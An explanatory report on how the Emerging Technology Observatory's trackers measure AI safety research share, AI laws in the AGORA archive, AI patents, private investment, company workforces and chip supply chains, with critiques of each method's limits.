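Semafor, the news site that first reported the 2% figure in April 2024, noted that some people in the safety field dislike definitions that go beyond threats to humanity's survival, while others welcome them. ETO responds that it made the definition broad on purpose, to cover many plausible views of safety, and that readers with a narrower concern may be looking at the wrong body of research. A narrower definition would make safety an even smaller part of AI research, so the broad one doesn't weaken the claim that the share is small. The broad definition is a bigger problem for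 claims about which country leads or how fast the field is growing, because research on bias and research on loss of control may have different leaders and growth rates.

Other critics could call the definition too narrow. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a simple alternative that counts any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety research, which would include work on privacy and policy. At Silva's ten conferences, adding the ethics papers to the safety papers raises the total from 3.1% to 9.2%. Nearly a quarter of those ethics papers are about privacy or surveillance.

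Semafor also pointed out that CSET had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose backer Dustin Moskovitz is a prominent advocate of AI safety. ETO chose a definition that makes the field look bigger, although such a funder might prefer evidence that the field is neglected.

Companies' unpublished research is harder to account for, and ETO says it can't tell how much there is. OpenAI and Anthropic are both missing from its top ten companies for safety articles, where Baidu is tenth with 76 articles in six years. IBM has 241, but that isn't enough to conclude that it does more for AI safety than OpenAI. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted companies' own papers, so it also missed unpublished research, as well as work that companies release in other forms. It mentions that companies have a commercial reason to keep some safety research secret,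 since research that also makes systems more capable could help competitors if published.

Unpublished research is missing from both the AI total and the safety total, so ETO's 3% share is wrong only if companies hide one kind of work more than the other. They have an obvious reason to hide research on making models more capable. If they publish their safety work more readily, safety's share of all research, public and private, is lower than 3%.

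China's count of 6,772 safety articles is probably too low because Chinese-language work is missing, and ETO warns against drawing firm conclusions from the Almanac about China's research output. But the 1.5% share compares safety articles in English with AI articles in English. It would mislead only if safety made up a different share of Chinese researchers' AI articles in Chinese than in English, and ETO has no data on that.

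There may also be a real difference in priorities. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on China's main AI conference, found that the country's leading AI companies generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of its own. But *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found that Chinese research on the risks of the most advanced models had grown substantially, to nearly 15 papers a month. ETO's count averages about 94 Chinese safety articles a month over six years, but most are probably about more ordinary topics, such as robustness and bias.

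The most general objection to counting papers is that it measures neither effort nor progress. A paper counts as one whether it took two students a month or a large team a year. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a January 2026 count of AI companies' publications, warns that its number may have little to do with what really matters.

Growth in the number of papers on a topic can mean that the topic is no longer about safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers, began as a safety topic and became a standard way to build chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that the number of papers on it on arXiv rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. ETO's definition of safety research includes alignment with human values, so some of these papers may well count even if they were written only to improve a product. ETO's guidelines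 partly guard against counting such papers by treating those that stress benchmark gains as less likely to qualify.

CSET itself has made the general case against relying on paper counts. *Studying Tech Competition Through Research Output* compared CSET's results for 2018 to 2022 with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. CSET found that US researchers had published more highly cited work on machine learning than Chinese researchers, while the institute found the reverse. The two used different databases and different ways of finding relevant papers. The institute also splits the credit for a paper according to the number of authors from each country, whereas CSET gives each country full credit. How credit is assigned matters because 28% of highly cited US papers on AI in 2021 were collaborations with China.

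A share of 2% or 3% does not show whether the world does too little safety research. ETO called it "a drop in the bucket", but Semafor said that 30,000 papers in a few years also sounds like a lot for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety had appeared before the Model T.

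## How the trackers of countries, companies, chips and laws work

ETO's other tools cover laws, patents, investment deals, company staff, chip suppliers and Chinese news. To count any of these, ETO must first define a single item. For example, a defence act with several provisions on AI could count as one law or several, and an invention patented in three countries could count as one patent or three.

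### What counts as an AI law

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, collects laws, official rules, technical standards and similar texts that deal with AI "directly and substantively". *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) explains how screeners apply this test. A bill fails if it mentions AI only in its introductory findings, but a law on self-driving cars or deepfakes can pass even if it never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

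AGORA covers only laws that directly address AI, which excludes most laws that predate modern machine learning. It leaves out the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, although the Act affects employers who use biased hiring software. It would include a new federal regulation that applied the Act to such software. This limit keeps the archive manageable, since almost any general law might affect AI. But a country that governs AI mainly through its existing laws will seem to have hardly any AI law, and a company can't use AGORA alone to find out which rules it must follow.

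Some AI provisions are in acts that are mostly about other subjects. The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets US defence policy each year, has AI provisions scattered through it, and AGORA turns them into separate documents. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* analyses 147 AI-related laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of which came from the five defence acts Congress passed in that period. The figure is therefore a fair measure of how many AI provisions Congress wrote, but it is much higher than the number of times Congress legislated on AI.

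### From text to tags

One person decides whether a document belongs in AGORA. Arnold and colleagues hoped to add a second screener if they ever had enough staff. According to ETO's documentation, the accepted document then goes through four steps:

1. The screener finds the official text, records its title, dates and status, and usually divides it into segments, such as sections.
2. A commercial language model drafts a summary of each segment and of the whole document.
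3. An annotator corrects the summaries and decides which of 77 tags apply to each segment.
4. A second annotator reviews everything and discusses any disagreements with the first. AGORA's leaders settle what the two can't.

The language model writes only summaries, and people assign the tags. Documents can appear in AGORA before anyone has reviewed them, but ETO marks these so that users can filter them out.

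The tags fall into five domains.

| Domain | What the tags record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Features of an AI system that make harm more likely | Bias |
| Harms | Damage that the document is meant to prevent | Harm to physical health or safety |
| Governance strategies | What the document does about AI | Evaluation |
| Incentives for compliance | Rewards for obeying and penalties for disobeying | Access to business opportunities |
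| Application domains | Sectors that the document specifically addresses | Transportation |

Annotators may consider only text that has practical effect, and only what it states or clearly implies. They judge each segment by itself, without looking up cross-references or definitions elsewhere in the law.

ETO's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA*, the first post in a 2026 series on state laws, describes the main provisions of Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (SB 149). As an illustration, the table below matches these provisions to tags using AGORA's published categories. The annotators' own tags may differ.

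| Provision of SB 149 | Likely tags |
|---|---|
| Businesses must disclose their use of generative AI in certain dealings with consumers | Disclosure; transparency |
| The state creates an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Creation of an institution |
| The office runs a "learning laboratory" to study AI and options for regulating it | Governance development |
| Companies may pilot AI systems under negotiated limits, safeguards and reporting requirements | Pilots and testbeds; perhaps evaluation |
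| Violations can lead to fines | Fines |

Evaluation is the hardest label to assign. AGORA defines it as requiring or encouraging the systematic evaluation of AI systems. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether a company that reports on its pilot is evaluating the system or only telling the state how many customers it had.

ETO found that governance development and disclosure were common strategies across SB 149 and three Utah laws from 2025. A fifth law, SB 271, restricts unauthorised AI impersonations but has no strategy tags, so anyone who searches Utah's laws by strategy will miss it.

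A tag shows that a law addresses a topic, but not how strict the law is. In March 2025, Utah amended its rules so that in many ordinary interactions a business must disclose its use of AI only if the consumer clearly asks. The disclosure tag fits both the original duty and the weaker one. The amendments are also separate laws, SB 226 and SB 332, so a user who reads only the original law, SB 149, may get the current rules wrong.

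The same problem affects laws on frontier AI, the most advanced models. California became the first state with a law specifically on the safety of these models when its governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws.

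ETO's *Exploring California's 2024 AI Bills in AGORA* compares SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to include a way to shut down their models, with penalties of up to 30% of a model's development cost. SB 53 instead requires developers to publish their safety protocols, and it caps the fines. A tag for fines would fit both bills but would not show the difference in penalties, which would matter a great deal to developers.

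### How consistent the tags are

To test consistency, Arnold and colleagues gave the same 21 documents to two pairs of people, each made up of an annotator and a validator. They report an average score of 91.4, with the lowest-scoring tag at 71.4. A second score averages 0.83, with a low of 0.43.

The paper calls the first score Guilford's g and the second Gwet's AC1, two statistics for measuring agreement, but these labels are probably wrong. The lowest score, 71.4, is exactly what 15 out of 21 comes to as a percentage, so the first score looks like the plain percentage of decisions on which the pairs agreed. The second matches the usual formula for Guilford's statistic:

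2 × 0.914 − 1 = 0.83 and 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.43.

The 91.4% agreement rate overstates how consistently the pairs applied tags, because most tags don't apply to most documents and the pairs count as agreeing whenever both leave a tag off. With 77 tags, 8.6% disagreement means between six and seven disputed tags per document, and the average AGORA document had about ten tags at the time. If the test documents were typical, the two pairs had about seven tags in common on each document, and each pair used about three that the other didn't.

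That is good enough for finding laws about bias or evaluation, but it is a weak basis for claiming, say, that 35% of one state's laws address bias and 30% of another's do. The test covered only tags for whole documents and took place before ETO published tags for individual segments, so it doesn't show how consistently annotators tag segments.

### What AGORA covers

AGORA had just over 330 documents at its launch in 2024, according to Arnold and colleagues. By June 2026 it had more than 1,000, including 67 from the previous four months, as ETO's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026) reports. ETO updates the downloadable version every month, so researchers who use AGORA should state which version they used.

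The archive mostly covers the United States. In July 2024, 140 of the 168 documents that annotators had finished were US federal laws or regulations, or parts of them. ETO aims to include every relevant federal law and regulation proposed or enacted since 2020, but it gathers state and foreign documents case by case. Seven of the 15 collections on AGORA's home page consist of provisions from defence authorization acts, and a single collection holds all Chinese law and policy.

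AGORA can be missing many laws even within the United States. California enacted 18 AI laws in 2024, but AGORA had only eight of them when ETO analysed the topic. Transparency and disclosure were the most common themes in those eight, but including the other ten could change that result.

Foreign documents can also be added to AGORA long after they are issued. ETO's June 2026 update featured a White House order issued that month alongside Ghana's national AI strategy, which dates from October 2023. A chart of AI laws by year will therefore change as ETO adds older documents. A ranking of countries by their number of AGORA documents largely reflects how thoroughly ETO has searched each country.

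Outside researchers have found the same limits. The MIT AI Risk Repository worked with CSET to sort about 1,000 AGORA documents by risk, using a language model. The project's *AI Governance Map* says that the documents are mostly American, in English and only proposed, and that the results don't represent the world. An earlier version of the map found that security weaknesses in AI systems were among the risks covered by the most documents, while environmental harm and the concentration of power were among those covered by the fewest. These findings may reflect lawmakers' priorities, but an archive with so many defence provisions would probably show a lot of interest in security anyway.

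### Patents and investment by country

The Country Activity Tracker combines ETO's counts of research articles with data on patents and private investment. CSET and the firm 1790 Analytics developed the method for identifying AI patents, which uses keywords and the classification codes that some patent offices assign. The tracker's data cover more than 360,000 AI patent families from 52 patent offices, according to ETO's documentation.

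ETO counts patent families because one invention can generate several documents. In the documentation's example, an inventor applies for a patent on a robot at the European Patent Office and receives it. She also applies for a patent on the robot in China and one on some software at the European office. These four documents cover two inventions, which the tracker counts as one granted patent and one application. Counting documents would give a higher total to inventors who file the same idea in many places.

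ETO assigns each patent family to the place where the inventor first filed, in the year of that filing. Both of Jane's inventions therefore count for the European Patent Office, wherever she lives. ETO uses first filings as a proxy for the inventor's country because it doesn't yet have data on inventors' nationality. The proxy is imperfect, and ETO notes that about half of US patent applications come from overseas. The error in the US total is probably smaller than this suggests, since a foreign inventor who files at home first and in the United States later counts for the home country. Still, the US total measures how many AI inventions were first filed in the United States, which is different from how many Americans made.

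Recent patent figures are even less complete than those for articles, because some patent offices take years to release their data. ETO marks the incomplete years in the dataset.

ETO takes its investment data from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and deals. ETO counts money that investors put into privately held AI companies in return for a stake. Crunchbase has gaps, especially for little-known companies, and ETO deliberately defines AI companies broadly. ETO publishes one total for deals with a disclosed value and another that adds estimates for the rest, so people can correctly quote different figures for the same country and year.

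The tracker leaves out listed companies because it measures private deals, such as venture capital rounds. It therefore misses much of what the largest technology firms spend on AI, such as the data centres that Microsoft and Alphabet pay for out of their own revenue. This skews comparisons between countries in favour of those where start-ups do most of the AI work. A start-up that goes public also drops out of later totals, even if it raises more money than before.

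Figures for cross-border deals need even more care. Suppose investors from the United States, Japan and Germany together put $100 million into a French AI company. Investors rarely disclose how much each contributed, so ETO can't divide the sum. According to the tracker's documentation, it credits the full $100 million to each of the three countries. Japan's figure therefore shows the total size of the French deals that Japanese investors joined, which may be many times what those investors paid. Adding the three countries' figures would count the same $100 million three times, giving $300 million.

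### Companies

PARAT, which ETO retired in May 2026, showed data on research, patents and staff side by side for hundreds of companies. In its launch post, ETO suggested using it to compare the AI workforces of Walmart and Google, or to find companies with many AI patents but very few research papers.

ETO's staff first compiled each company's names, subsidiaries and identification codes so that software could find its records in other databases. Papers came from the Merged Academic Corpus. A joint paper counted in full for each company, as papers shared between countries do in ETO's national figures.

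The staff figures came from public LinkedIn profiles, which the firm Revelio Labs sorts into 1,000 job roles. CSET's researchers counted people in 111 highly technical roles, and people in 26 borderline roles if they had a technical degree. From this group they selected "AI workers", who had jobs in data science or technical research. If the job required a bachelor's degree, the person also needed a degree in computer science, computer engineering or electrical engineering. If the job required a doctorate, the person needed one related to AI.

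These rules estimate who is likely to work with AI, so a computer science graduate who forecasts a supermarket's sales with simple statistics could count as an AI worker. The figures are much less reliable outside the United States, because fewer people there use LinkedIn, and China and Russia block it. PARAT could roughly compare the AI workforces of Google and Walmart, but a comparison of Google and Baidu would mostly have reflected differences in LinkedIn use.

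ETO last updated the frozen dataset in October 2025, but the staff figures date from late 2024 and the list of S&P 500 companies from May 2024, according to ETO's documentation. Dividing a company's papers by its AI workers would therefore combine newer papers with older staff numbers. The patent growth figures are older still, since they cover the latest three years with complete data, usually a period between three and six years ago.

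The yearly counts of papers and patents remain useful as a record of the decade before 2025. A researcher could use them to see which companies patented heavily while publishing little, or as a baseline for newer data. ETO chose the companies to suit CSET's research and users' requests, so an average across all of them is a poor measure of the industry as a whole. The company names and identification codes may stay useful longest, because researchers can use them to match the same companies in other databases without repeating months of tedious work. They would still need to check for mergers and new subsidiaries.

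### Chips and Chinese-language news

ETO's staff compile the Supply Chain Explorer's data by hand, so a market share stays the same until someone updates it. Users should check a figure's date before quoting it, especially where export controls or new factories may have changed the market. Market share also doesn't show how easily buyers could switch suppliers. For example, a firm with 20% of a chemical's sales may be the only one that makes it pure enough for the most advanced chips.

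Scout's editors publish digests of their favourite items from the Chinese-language writing it covers. The thirtieth, which ETO's home page lists for 21 July to 22 September 2026, is headlined "U.S. safety filters send Hugging Face to a Chinese model". Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models. Such a story can alert an analyst to something English-language news has missed. But editors pick stories because they are interesting, so an analyst can't judge how common a view is in China even from a long run of digests.
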